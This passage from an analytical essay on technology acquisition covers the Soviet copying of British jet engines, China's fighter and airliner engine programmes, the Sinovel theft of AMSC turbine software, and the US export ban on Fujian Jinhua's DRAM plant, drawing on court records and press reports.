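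By 2026 China had more than 300 J-20s, according to National Security Journal. Gilli and Gilli's standard is whether the aircraft matches the F-22, which the size of the fleet doesn't show. But a neighbouring air force might reasonably care more about how many J-20s China has.

### Hiring people instead of stealing papers

Knowledge is harder to stop at a border than equipment such as a centrifuge rotor, which a customs officer can seize. Rules about whom an expert may work for or teach are hard to enforce once the expert has left the country.

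Experts can also notice mistakes that nobody thought to write about. The laboratory that lost six months and £2,000 on its electrodes, as much as the most expensive laser cost, could have learned an easier method from another laboratory. The Soviet Union must have paid the German scientists at Elektrostal very little compared with the value of the months they probably saved. A state that already has the drawings can therefore usually fill the gap more cheaply by hiring someone who has done the work than by stealing more documents.

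The number of people the state must hire depends on the product. One experienced visitor could be enough for a laser. Britain had more than twenty Los Alamos veterans and still needed five years to build a bomb, partly because they had seen only some of the work of a laboratory of 3,000 people. Andrea Gilli dismisses the idea that kidnapping one key engineer would be enough for a modern fighter.

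The employer also needs staff who can learn from the expert. Libya's foreign specialist worked in the country for about a decade without producing a centrifuge. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, writes that a nuclear weapon requires, among other things, institutions that can manage a large construction project. A state can't acquire such institutions by recruiting individuals from abroad. Available experts don't always find such employers either. The Soviet collapse left experienced weapons scientists unemployed, but Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* raises the question of where aspiring nuclear states found their workforce if they were not recruiting these people. Andrea Gilli expects experience in weapons production to fade quickly when nobody uses it, so experts may have less to offer a state that waits too long to hire them.

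## 1946 to 2026: copied jet engines and the parts that were hardest to make

A country with too few experienced people can also buy the finished product and take it apart. Soviet engineers did this with British jet engines in 1947, and Soviet factories were mass-producing a copy within about three years. China began work on its WS-10 fighter engine in the mid-1980s and was still buying Russian engines for new fighters more than thirty years later. Between the two projects, engine makers greatly changed the hot section, the part of the engine exposed to burning gas.

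### The Nene and the MiG-15

In the spring of 1946 the Soviet government asked to buy two models of Rolls-Royce jet engine, the Nene and the smaller Derwent, and the right to manufacture them. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* reports that Moscow hinted Britain could lose the Soviet timber it needed if it refused. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that the Soviets might be producing copies in as little as three to five years. Rolls-Royce was confident of staying well ahead, and the prime minister, Clement Attlee, approved the sale.

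Britain refused to sell the manufacturing rights, which it classed as secret in July 1946. The supply minister told Parliament that Rolls-Royce was given permission to sell ten Nenes in September 1946 and 15 more in March 1947 (Hansard, 1948). The Soviet Union received 55 engines in all, these 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents. Selling an engine as simple as the Nene passed on more technology than the Pentagon's 1976 task force implied when it ranked such sales low among the ways of transferring technology.

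In December 1946 the Soviet aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan, the engine designer Vladimir Klimov and a metallurgist toured British factories. According to *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (Placha Hetman, 2020), an enthusiast's history, the Soviet government secretly ordered its engineers to copy both engines on 15 February 1947, a month before the first Derwents left England. Placha Hetman also says that Soviet intelligence had obtained documents on the engines, so the engineers may have had more than the hardware to work from.

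Accounts of how quickly the Soviets copied the engine and fielded the MiG-15 differ by about a year. Smithsonian magazine says that copies were flying in the first MiG-15s 18 months after the first delivery, and that the Soviets were producing whole squadrons six months later. RAF Museum's *Mikoyan-Gurevich MiG-15bis* puts the fighter in service in 1948. A. R. W. Low, a junior supply minister, said in Hansard (1953) that the MiG-15 had reached Soviet squadrons by October 1949, and that an almost exact copy of the Nene was in quantity production by then. Low's date for production is only the latest possible start, since it could have begun before British officials knew of it. The Soviets therefore took roughly two to three years from the first delivery to field the fighter with copied engines, somewhat less than Bevin had feared.

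The hardest input to replace was Nimonic 80, the nickel alloy used in British turbine blades. It resists creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under a steady load. The Soviet substitute stretched much faster, and blades in the RD-500, the Soviet copy of the Derwent, lengthened until they damaged the turbine. Placha Hetman writes that the factory rejected more than 30 per cent of its blade castings and that the engines rarely lasted the promised 100 hours between overhauls. The RD-500 did match the thrust of the engines Britain had delivered. Each engine took 20,000 hours of labour at first, but the factory had cut this to 4,700 by March 1949.

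The Soviet air force accepted these faults because the fighter was still very good even though it often needed new engines. Klimov's team then enlarged the Nene copy's combustion chambers and turbine, which raised its thrust by about a fifth. In 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing that the Soviet version was better than any American jet engine in use.

Low estimated that the sale had cut Britain's lead from five years in 1946 to three or less in 1949, saving the Soviet Union about two years. His party had opposed the Labour government responsible for the sale, so he had a motive to stress the damage. The Soviet Union was also developing other engines. According to an intelligence report reproduced by History Commons, Alexander Mikulin built and tested a more powerful engine in 1946 and 1947. It failed many times, and analysts thought he had dropped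 it when the Nene became available. By May 1954 new Soviet bombers were flying over Red Square with engines that seemed more powerful than Britain's best. Without the Nene, the Soviet Union would probably still have had a good jet engine a few years later, though perhaps not in time for the Korean War.

George Wigg, the Labour member who defended the sale in 1953, said engineers had told him that the real secret was the know-how, which nobody could get just by having the engine. They were wrong about the Nene but would have been largely right about later engines.

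### Gas hotter than the melting point

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, a wheel of blades that drives the compressor. Hotter gas gives more thrust from an engine of the same size. In the Derwent, the gas reached the turbine at 849 °C, according to Placha Hetman. A solid blade of good alloy could survive that. In a modern fighter engine, the gas can exceed 1,600 °C, while the nickel alloys used for blades melt at around 1,350 °C.

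The blades survive because the engine cools them with air from the compressor. This air is several hundred degrees hot, but much cooler than the gas. It flows through winding channels inside the blade and leaves through tiny holes in the surface, where it forms a protective film. A thin ceramic coating also insulates the metal. If one hole is blocked, the metal around it overheats.

To make such a blade, a foundry begins with a ceramic core shaped like the cooling channels. Workers mould wax around the core in the shape of the blade, coat the wax with more ceramic to form a shell, and melt the wax out. They pour in molten alloy under vacuum, then dissolve the core with chemicals, which leaves the channels empty. The core is brittle and can shift or break during casting. A small shift makes one wall of the blade too thin, and the foundry may not discover this until it inspects the finished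 part.

Ordinary cast metal is made of many small crystals, and at high temperature it tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between them, so foundries grow the whole blade as a single crystal. They draw the mould slowly out of the hot part of the furnace so the metal freezes from the bottom up. Many crystals start to grow, but a narrow spiral passage below the blade lets only one through, and that one fills the mould. If the furnace is slightly too cool or the mould moves too fast, a second crystal can form and ruin the blade.

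Single-crystal blades last longer under heat and repeated stress, resist corrosion better, melt at a higher temperature and can have thinner walls, which saves weight (Langston, 2025). The American firm Pratt & Whitney began developing them about 60 years ago, and the F-22's engines use them (*Single-Crystal Turbine Blades Earn ASME Milestone Status*, Machine Design, 2018).

### Discs made from powder

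The blades fit into a heavy disc that spins thousands of times a minute. The engine casing can usually contain a broken blade, but fragments of a burst disc can cut through an aircraft. The strongest disc alloys contain so many ingredients that they separate as a large block cools, which leaves weak spots. Manufacturers avoid this by spraying the molten alloy into fine droplets, which freeze into powder before the ingredients can separate. They sieve the powder, seal it in a container, and use heat and pressure to turn it into solid metal, which they forge and machine into a disc. A speck of dirt in the powder can start a crack in the disc years later.

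Even the most experienced manufacturers make mistakes with this process, and a thief could copy every drawing of a turbine disc without learning how to keep the metal powder clean. In 2023 Pratt & Whitney had to recall engines used on Airbus airliners because of contaminated powder. FlightGlobal reported that at least 1,200 of 3,000 engines would need early inspections. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, later said an investigation had found an increased risk of flaws in all powder-metal parts of certain engines, not just the turbine discs it had already ordered airlines to inspect. AirInsight's *CFM LEAP and GEnx also affected by powder metal contamination* adds that Pratt & Whitney's competitors also had to replace parts. The affected engines include the LEAP family, which powers China's C919 airliner.

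### Finding out how parts fail

Engineers learn how long a part lasts by running it until it fails. They take the engine apart, look for cracks and stretched blades, change the design or the process, and test again. Drawings show the final design but not the failures that led to it, so anyone who copies the engine but alters the design or the process has to repeat some of the tests.

A standard rule of thumb for creep, the Larson–Miller formula, shows how sensitive a blade is to small errors:

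T × (20 + log₁₀ t) = constant

T is the metal's temperature in kelvin, t is the number of hours until it fails, and the constant depends on the alloy and the load. Suppose a blade lasts 10,000 hours at 1,000 °C (1,273 K). If a copied blade has slightly worse cooling channels and its metal runs 20 degrees hotter, the formula gives a life of about 4,250 hours. At 50 degrees hotter, it gives about 1,250 hours.

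Testing the original blade for its full life would take almost 14 months of continuous running, and three failed designs in a row could take more than three years. Engineers can shorten the tests by running parts hotter than normal, but then they must rely on a formula like this one to predict how the parts will behave in service. More money pays for more test stands, and an experienced team has fewer failures, but neither makes a long test much shorter.

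An air force can put up with short-lived engines if it buys enough of them. A fleet of 100 twin-engine fighters, each flying 200 hours a year, uses 40,000 engine-hours. If an engine lasts 1,000 hours between overhauls, the fleet needs 40 overhauls or replacements a year. If it lasts only 100 hours, the nominal life of the RD-500, the fleet needs 400.

### A Russian airframe and a Chinese engine

Even with the manufacturer's help, China could not quickly copy a British jet engine. In 1975 Rolls-Royce sold it a licence to build the Spey, a fighter engine, and supplied documents and training. Engines assembled in China passed their tests around 1980, but China did not make the Spey entirely from its own parts and materials until about 2003. Part of this delay was due to weak demand, because the bomber that used the engine arrived late and China could buy second-hand Speys from Britain.

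In the 1990s China bought Su-27 fighters from Russia and then a licence to assemble its own, which it called the J-11. The licence did not cover making the engine, the AL-31F, so Russia supplied it ready-made. In the 2000s Chinese engineers developed the J-11B, a version with Chinese electronics that Russia regarded as an unlicensed copy. They had copied the airframe within about a decade of receiving the first Su-27s, but the Chinese engine intended for the J-11B, the WS-10, was not ready.

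Work on the WS-10 had started around 1986. Officials approved the design at the end of 2005, and it entered regular service in the twin-engine J-11B around 2010, after several years of quality problems. China kept buying Russian engines for the J-10, which has no second engine to get the pilot home if the first fails. It began fitting the WS-10 to production J-10s only around 2020, which is probably the best public sign of when the air force came to trust the engine.

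Chinese engines soon replaced Russian ones in other aircraft. The J-20 stealth fighter entered service with Russian engines but appeared with Chinese ones at the 2021 Zhuhai air show, according to Li (2026), in *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A*. In December 2026 Lenta.ru's *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (2026) reported that China would display the J-15T, a carrier-based fighter, with Chinese engines instead of the Russian AL-31F. China no longer needs Russian engines to build its main fighters, although it still flies many older aircraft that use them.

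The J-20's designers had wanted a more powerful engine, the WS-15, which had been in development since the 1990s. They built an upgraded fighter, the J-20A, to use it. *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) describes a prototype taxiing in December 2022 and another reportedly flying by June 2023. On 4 December 2026, the J-20A flew in a rehearsal for that month's Zhuhai show. Even if the WS-15 performs well at an air show, it may wear out quickly, and China hasn't published how long it lasts.

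| Engine | Start of work | First service | Reliable use | End of dependence on imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet copy of the Nene | 1947 | 1948 or 1949 | Early 1950s | About 1949 |
| WS-10 | About 1986 | About 2010 | About 2020 | 2020 to 2026, for new fighters |
| WS-15 | 1990s | Mid-2020s, in the J-20A | Not public | Replaces the WS-10 rather than an import |
| CJ-1000A (airliner engine) | About 2009 | None by December 2026 | None | None |

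### What the spies wanted

Chinese intelligence officers tried to shorten this work by stealing from Western engine makers. Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, wanted to know how GE Aviation made fan blades and their casing from carbon-fibre composites. In 2017 he arranged for a GE engineer to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. The FBI found out, and the engineer agreed to cooperate. Xu then asked for design information and a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. In April 2018 he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer, and police arrested him there. An American jury convicted him of attempted economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in November 2021. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, but the United States released him in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

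The fan is at the cold front end of the engine, so even complete success would not have taught Xu's superiors how to cast a turbine blade. But Xu was looking for an engineer as well as files. An engineer who comes to lecture can answer questions and might come again.

Other cases had different targets:

- Zheng Xiaoqing, an engineer at GE's power business, took files on turbine seals, which stop gas leaking around moving parts, and hid some of them inside a picture of a sunset. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage in 2022.
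- In 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese intelligence officers, a group of hackers and two employees of a French engine maker's factory in Suzhou. The indictment describes a campaign between 2010 and 2015 to steal data on an airliner engine at a time when a Chinese state company was developing a similar one. The accused have not stood trial.
- Wenxia Man, a Californian, tried to buy complete engines for the F-35, F-22 and F-16 for export to China. A jury convicted her in 2016.

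Man's attempt resembles the purchase of the Nene, but an F-35 engine would have been much harder to copy, because engineers could not have worked out from the blades and discs the furnace settings and powder handling used to make them.

The court cases are a poor measure of how much espionage helped, because investigators arrested Xu before he got what he wanted and successful thefts may never reach a court. *Chinese Cyber Espionage* (Ellis, 2015), a thesis by a US Air Force captain, instead examined how China had obtained its modern weapons. Ellis concluded that most came mainly from purchases, Chinese research and traditional spying, and that hacking was not the critical factor. She had only public sources, so she could have missed some thefts. But the slow progress of the WS-10 fits her conclusion, since China would not have needed to buy so many Russian engines if stolen files had solved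 the WS-10's main problems.

### The C919 and the suspension of 2025

Airlines need more durable and reliable engines than air forces do. They expect an engine to fly for many thousands of hours before an overhaul, and they lose money whenever it needs unexpected repairs. China's C919, a competitor to the Airbus A320, has therefore used an imported engine, the LEAP-1C, since its first flight in 2017. The engine comes from CFM, a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran.

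In late May 2025, during a trade dispute in which China had restricted rare earth exports, the United States suspended licences to sell these engines and related technology to China. It restored them about five weeks later, in early July, and the C919's maker could keep building in the meantime with the engines it already had. A suspension of a year or two would have been far more serious, because the C919 had no other certified engine. China's control of rare earths gave it bargaining power that a thief who needs an embargoed part does not ordinarily have.

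China's replacement is the CJ-1000A. Its developer, founded in 2009, first ran a complete engine in 2018. According to the Chinese news report *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026), the developer had completed most of the tests needed for Chinese certification by late 2026 and expected certification in 2027 or 2028. The tests cover high-altitude flight, icing, and swallowing water and birds. The design targets include 13.5 tonnes of thrust and fuel consumption 7 per cent below the LEAP-1C's, but the developer has yet to show these figures in airline service.

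Certifying the CJ-1000A engine is one step in a long process before commercial use, according to The Star's *China’s jet engine powers towards certification and test flights, sources say* (2026). Engineers must also fit the engine to a C919, test how it affects the wing, structure and flight controls, and get the changed aircraft certified. Regulators will also inspect the quality of mass production. The C919 took more than five years from first flight to certification. An engine change should take less time, but passenger service before about 2030 looks unlikely.

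### Denial or difficulty

The United States and the European Union have restricted arms sales to China since 1989, and members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom, control equipment and know-how for casting single-crystal blades. Russia sold China engines but not the ability to make them. These limits must have slowed Chinese engineers, who had to develop furnaces and processes that they might otherwise have bought.

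CFM launched the LEAP airliner engine in 2008, and airlines were flying it by 2016. If the CJ-1000A enters service in 2030, China will have taken about 21 years to do what took CFM eight. Free trade could not have made a beginner faster than CFM, so export controls and refusals to teach can account for at most about 13 of those years. The real figure is probably much smaller, because CFM's parent companies had been making jet engines for decades and would hardly have taught a future competitor their best methods even if their governments had allowed it.

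The licensed Spey is the strongest evidence that the work on fighter engines was itself slow. China had the owner's help with this 1960s engine and still took more than 25 years to make all of it at home. The WS-10 was more advanced and China had no such help with it, yet it took a similar time to enter service. Denial may have added several years to the WS-10's development, but it seems unlikely to account for most of the time.

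Russian engines for the J-10, J-11 and early J-20 also limited the effect of the delay, because China could put these fighters into service without waiting for the WS-10. The J-20 joined the air force in 2017, but its intended performance had to wait several more years for the WS-15. The imports may also have prolonged the work by making a reliable Chinese engine less urgent. If Russia had refused to sell, China might have finished the WS-10 sooner, but it would have had far fewer modern fighters in the meantime.

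## 2011: Sinovel's stolen turbine software, in use within three months

Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, was running stolen software in its turbines 87 days after an insider copied it. Chinese engineers had needed more than twenty years to bring the WS-10 engine into service. Sinovel had already built thousands of turbines with electronics that could run the software, so it needed no new factory or material to use it.

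### What the software did

American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company, supplied the electronics for Sinovel's turbines and the software that ran them. Sinovel's standard 1.5-megawatt turbine contained as much as $200,000 worth of electronics, according to Riley and Vance (2012) in *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies*. The two main electronic parts were an industrial computer, which controlled such things as the angle of the blades, and a power converter, the PM3000, which turned the generator's output into electricity that the grid could use. The two parts exchanged signals within milliseconds.

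The most valuable piece of software, called "low voltage ride-through", let the turbine's computer and converter keep it running when the grid's voltage dropped, as it can when a tree falls on a power line. Wind farms used to disconnect during these drops because, according to the converter maker ABB, turbines could not recover quickly enough to stay stable. This does little harm if only a few turbines are running, but when hundreds disconnect at once, the grid loses their power while its voltage is already low. In April 2011, 1,346 Chinese turbines shut down suddenly and disrupted the grid in two provinces.

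China was preparing to require this of existing turbines, so Sinovel had to upgrade thousands of machines. AMSC had the software, and it thought it had some leverage because all of Sinovel's 1.5-megawatt turbines used AMSC's electronics.

AMSC did not share its source code, the readable version of software that programmers write and edit. The turbines held only compiled code, which machines can run but people find very hard to change. In 2010 AMSC's engineers found altered software on a Sinovel turbine in the Gobi Desert. Josh Mayers, the FBI agent who later ran the investigation, told the Center for Anti-Counterfeiting and Product Protection's *Brand Protection Stories* (2021) that AMSC responded by adding encryption and a time limit that would shut the software off if Sinovel stopped paying.

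The encryption seems to have worked against outsiders. Daniel McGahn, AMSC's chief executive, said in CBS News' *The Great Brain Robbery* (2016) that he believed Sinovel had tried and failed to work out how the software functioned. Riley and Vance report, however, that Sinovel's engineers decrypted a version they had obtained in 2010, so they were probably stuck on the newer one. Sinovel then looked for someone inside AMSC.

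### From the copying to the first test

Dejan Karabasevic, a Serbian engineer, headed the automation department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary in Klagenfurt. He liked servicing turbines in China and resented being called back to a management job. On 26 February 2011 a Sinovel manager emailed him a contract worth about $1.7 million over six years, which would have roughly doubled his pay, according to the indictment quoted in Green Building Advisor's *A Chinese Firm Is Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets*. On 7 March, working from Klagenfurt, he copied the PM3000's source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin. He gave notice that month. He had about three months of leave to use up, and he kept his access to the company's systems by misleading the personnel department.

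Sinovel gave him a flat in Beijing and a test bench with copies of the two main electronic parts. According to his confession, he spent five days from 10 May adapting the code, and then he and three Sinovel employees tried it on working turbines. About 2 June, Zhao Haichun, a Sinovel technology manager, wrote to tell him that 21 turbines in Gansu province had passed a voltage test, "all because of you". AMSC later told a Beijing court that the stolen code was in more than 1,000 turbines by July.

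AMSC discovered the theft in June, when its technicians investigated why a turbine had kept turning after the time limit in the company's test software should have stopped it. They found that the turbine was running a version AMSC had not released. Austrian police arrested Karabasevic within weeks, and he pleaded guilty in September. According to PiMagazine Asia's *Sinovel Indicted for Stealing Trade Secrets*, Sinovel had paid him only $20,000 and never gave him the promised job.

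Sinovel went on using the software without Karabasevic. On 25 October it copied a compiled version into a turbine in Charlestown, Massachusetts, AMSC's home state. Shepard (2013), in *China's Sinovel Indicted in the United States for Stealing AMSC Trade Secrets*, counts four such turbines there. FBI agents told Sinovel that the turbines would be offline for a grid inspection, then climbed them at night and copied the software. It matched the code that Karabasevic had stolen and modified.

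### Why the theft worked so quickly

Most of the 87 days passed before Karabasevic started on the code. The successful test came just over three weeks after 10 May. AMSC had already solved the engineering problem, so he mainly had to remove the company's protections and get the upgrade running on turbines in the field. AMSC's general counsel put the cost of recreating the software at several tens of millions of dollars (Powell, 2013, *Testimony of John W. Powell*).

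Sinovel needed the source code to change the program, because a compiled copy would have kept AMSC's encryption and time limit. It also had Karabasevic, who knew how to make the changes. He was not the software's only author, but he had serviced these turbines and understood how the parts worked together. The British laboratories that tried to build a laser from written instructions had no such person. Sinovel needed his skill only briefly, since it could install the finished program in Massachusetts after his arrest.

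Once the program worked, Sinovel could make identical copies at almost no cost, whereas the Dresden chip factory had to deal with defects on every wafer. Stolen AI weights could be copied in the same way for use on accelerators that the thief already had.

AMSC's encryption was the only control that delayed Sinovel. AMSC added it after finding the altered software in late summer or early autumn 2010, and the stolen code was running by June 2011, so the delay was at most about nine months. It may have been shorter, because Sinovel wanted an upgrade that AMSC had not yet released.

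### Where Sinovel got the electronics

The converter was the most likely obstacle for Sinovel, because the stolen code was written for AMSC's PM3000, which Sinovel did not make. But AMSC had told its shareholders in 2010 that it had already shipped thousands of sets of components to Sinovel, and Sinovel used the AMSC converters already in its turbines for the upgrade. AMSC's *Annual Report FY2011* (2012) says the company believed that Karabasevic had written a modification to get around the encryption on these converters. The turbines in Massachusetts also used AMSC's hardware.

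On 31 March 2011, 24 days after the copying, Sinovel refused a shipment of AMSC components worth about $65 million. A ban that spring on selling converters to China would therefore not have stopped the upgrade.

Each new turbine, however, needed a new converter. Sinovel had prepared for this before the theft. In 2010 its president, Han Junliang, helped set up Dalian Guotong Electric to make converters. He became its chairman, and Sinovel took a stake of about 20 per cent. In July 2011 AMSC's investigators opened a Sinovel turbine and found that someone had replaced the AMSC converter with a nearly identical one from Guotong. It was running the older AMSC software that Sinovel had decrypted.

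Guotong could not yet replace AMSC as a supplier. *Is Sinovel Planning to Replace American Superconductor?* (2011), an investment blog post, reported in May that Guotong lacked the capacity and that its 2011 contract covered 4 per cent of Sinovel's total. The figures came from a hedge fund that was betting against AMSC's shares and so had no reason to make Guotong look small. According to *Country Focus* (2012), Sinovel installed 2,939 megawatts of turbines in China in 2011. That is equivalent to about 1,960 of its standard machines, of which 4 per cent is fewer than 80. Most of the rest presumably contained AMSC parts that Sinovel had received before April, or converters from other suppliers.

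Sinovel could buy converters from other suppliers. ABB, for example, sold wind turbine converters with ride-through built in. AMSC said in Windtech International's *AMSC filing criminal and civil complaints against Sinovel* that the stolen code could also let Sinovel use other manufacturers' components. Fitting a different converter would still have taken some engineering, but converters were ordinary industrial equipment made by several companies. AMSC's leverage over Sinovel had come mainly from the software, which Sinovel now had.

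### Sinovel's account

Sinovel gave several explanations for dropping AMSC. According to Powell, it first said its factories had too much stock. In September 2011 it told North American Windpower that AMSC's products did not meet the requirements of the contract or the Chinese grid (*Sinovel Strikes Back Against AMSC's Infringement Claims*). Power Magazine's *AMSC Former Employee Convicted in Sinovel Intellectual Property Case* reports that Sinovel also said it had developed the ride-through technology itself and had suggested the improvements to AMSC years before. Sinovel filed counterclaims of about $207 million.

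At the trial in Wisconsin in January 2018, Sinovel argued that there was no proof Karabasevic had taken the code without permission, and that AMSC had not protected it properly, according to GBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018). The jury took less than half a day to convict Sinovel of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud.

Zhao's message about the Gansu test and the matching code in Massachusetts make it very hard to believe that Sinovel developed the upgrade independently. Sinovel's complaints about quality could still be partly true, but faulty converters would not explain why it had AMSC's source code. AMSC denied the complaints, and the two companies settled their remaining lawsuits in July 2018.

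### What the theft cost each side

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Unpaid goods and future orders | More than $800 million |
| Fall in the value of AMSC's shares | More than $1 billion |
| AMSC's losses, as found by the court | More than $550 million |
| Fine | $1.5 million |
| Settlement | $57.5 million |
| Sinovel's payments to other victims | $850,000 |

These figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, which also reports that AMSC lost almost 700 jobs, more than half its workforce. AMSC's revenue fell from $287 million to $77 million in a year.

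Prosecutors said Sinovel stole the software to avoid paying the $800 million, but its saving must have been much smaller. AMSC said about $720 million of that was for components it had not delivered, and Sinovel would have had to buy substitutes for any new turbines it built. Sinovel did get the upgrade and the goods it had already received without paying for them, and it could switch to cheaper converters.

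In April, AMSC's shares fell by 40 per cent in a day when the company announced that Sinovel had refused the shipment. Nobody at AMSC knew about the stolen code until two months later, so investors were reacting to the loss of a customer that provided about three-quarters of AMSC's business. The theft probably explains why Sinovel felt able to leave, but Sinovel also had a lot of unsold stock and might have cut its orders anyway.

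The punishment was light by comparison. *China's corporate spying* (Foley, 2013) reported that when prosecutors brought the charges in 2013, Sinovel faced a possible fine of $4.8 billion, slightly more than its total assets. Sinovel paid $1.5 million, the legal maximum. The settlement was also less than the $62 million that AMSC said Sinovel already owed for delivered goods in March 2011. It included a licence for Sinovel to use some AMSC technology in one type of turbine, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Court fines Sinovel $1.5M for AMSC theft*.

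### Sinovel's decline

Sinovel was the world's second-largest turbine maker in 2010 and still China's second-largest in 2011. By January 2018 its shares traded at 1.47 yuan, about 23 US cents, according to AFP's *China wind turbine-maker guilty of stealing US trade secrets* (2018). The Shanghai Stock Exchange delisted the company in 2020.

Sinovel was in trouble before the theft. Riley and Vance report that China had more than 80 turbine makers in a market that analysts thought could support about ten, and that the price of a 1.5-megawatt turbine had fallen about 40 per cent. At the end of 2010 Sinovel had $1.7 billion of unsold stock, and its customers owed it another $2 billion.

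The falling prices also help to explain the theft. Sinovel had agreed to fixed prices with AMSC, so AMSC's share of the cost of a turbine rose from about 12 per cent in 2008 to 18 per cent in 2011. But even if Sinovel had got the electronics for free, the saving would have offset less than half of the fall in turbine prices. Sinovel could use the stolen software to bring old turbines up to the new grid standards, but not to increase demand for new ones.

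The theft did hurt Sinovel abroad, where it hoped to sell the turbines it could not sell at home. Its first major international deal, with an Irish developer, fell through in 2011 after AMSC made the theft public. AMSC also threatened to sue in any country that imported turbines containing its code. Losing these exports probably made Sinovel's decline somewhat worse, but the glut in China would have hurt the company badly anyway.

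## 2016 to 2026: two Chinese memory makers, one of them cut off from equipment

Sinovel already owned the electronics that its stolen code ran on, but Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned maker of memory chips, was still buying machines for its factory when the United States cut off the supply in October 2018. Jinhua's Taiwanese partner later admitted stealing trade secrets from the American firm Micron, although a court acquitted Jinhua. Another Chinese firm, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), could buy foreign machines for longer. South Korean prosecutors say CXMT used stolen files, and by 2026 it was the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM.

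### UMC, Micron and the files

Jinhua began in February 2016 with $5.65 billion from the Chinese government and state bodies. Its only purpose was to make DRAM, but it had no DRAM process. United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker, agreed to develop one while Jinhua built the factory. Jinhua promised $300 million for development equipment and another $400 million for UMC as the work progressed, according to the US Department of Justice's indictment of both companies, *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation, et al* (2018).

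UMC made chips designed by other companies and had no advanced DRAM technology of its own. In September 2015 it hired Chen Zhengkun, who had run Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, and Chen recruited engineers from Micron. Prosecutors alleged that one of them, Wang Yungming, took more than 900 files when he left in April 2016. He had told Micron he was going to work for his family's business.

Three of the files, each between 233 and 360 pages long, described the whole manufacturing process for three successive generations of Micron chip. Chipmakers label each generation with a size in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means more memory fits on a wafer. Files like these record the process settings, which the East German engineers could learn little about from photographing chips layer by layer.

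UMC confirmed part of this story when it pleaded guilty. According to the US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*, UMC's IT department found Micron's material on the computer of another recruit, He Jianting. Chen then approved two laptops that were not connected to the company network, so staff could read the files unnoticed. Wang used one file to adjust UMC's design rules, which set, for example, the distances between parts of a chip.

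Even with this help, UMC was developing what it called a 32-nanometre process, about three generations behind the newest one in Micron's files.

In October 2016, Chen and Chinese officials visited three chip equipment makers in California: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor. In February 2017, Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices, and Chen became president of Jinhua. Micron sued both companies that December, but Jinhua continued construction.

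### The Entity List decision

By the autumn of 2018 Jinhua had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line that produced 5,000 usable wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions*. The plant had cost about $6 billion, and Jinhua was within months of its deadline for starting full production of about 60,000 wafers a month.

On 30 October the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, its list of organisations to which nobody may sell controlled American goods without a licence. Officials would review licence applications with a "presumption of denial". The department's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018) justifies the decision partly on the grounds that Jinhua was "nearing completion of substantial production capacity", probably with technology of American origin, and that its output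 would threaten the American firms that supply memory for military systems. Officials can list a company if they reasonably believe it poses a significant risk, so they did not have to wait for a court to decide whether Jinhua had stolen anything.

The licence rule (Federal Register, 2018) allowed goods already on their way to China to arrive, but the equipment suppliers' staff left almost at once. Applied Materials' staff packed up on the day of the announcement. Lam and KLA recalled their engineers, and the Dutch company ASML pulled out within days, abandoning its work on a second production line. The rule also covered American goods and technology re-exported from other countries, which may explain why ASML left so quickly. UMC suspended its research for Jinhua on 31 October.

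The ban cost the suppliers money too. In November Applied Materials issued a weak sales forecast, partly because it had expected "meaningful" sales to Jinhua.

### Why the plant could not run alone

TrendForce, a market research firm, lists equipment for etching, deposition and process control as the main products of Lam, Applied Materials and KLA. Deposition machines add thin layers to the wafer, and process-control machines measure it between steps so engineers can correct errors before losing a whole batch. ASML makes the lithography machines.

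A DRAM factory needs all four kinds because every wafer passes through them many times. CXMT's process has 615 steps, and a factory that lacks the machine for any one of them cannot finish any wafers.

Small errors also add up over so many steps. If each of 615 steps succeeds on 99.9 per cent of the chips, and failures are independent, about 54 per cent of the chips survive the whole process. If each step succeeds on 99.5 per cent, only about 5 per cent survive. A factory therefore depends on engineers who can keep each machine precisely adjusted, and the suppliers' staff usually know most about how to do that.

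Jinhua's building was largely ready, but the company still had to buy much of the equipment it needed to expand from 5,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. Its pilot line was also in trouble. In early 2019 a Financial Times report carried by BusinessDay said that Jinhua was rapidly running out of imported materials and would have to stop production by March. More than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua had gone home. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that UMC dissolved its DRAM team.

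Before that, Jinhua had improved its yield more than people gave it credit for, a person involved in the partnership told the Financial Times. Its engineers were evidently skilled enough to make working chips, at least while UMC's people were there.

Jinhua looked for equipment in Japan and South Korea, and NAURA, a Beijing toolmaker, kept delivering. But Jinhua had few places to look, because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together produce most of the world's exported chipmaking equipment, according to *Preserving the Chokepoints*, a brief from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. A replacement machine also behaves a little differently from the original, so engineers have to adjust the process, and Jinhua was losing the engineers who could do this.

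### What the courts decided

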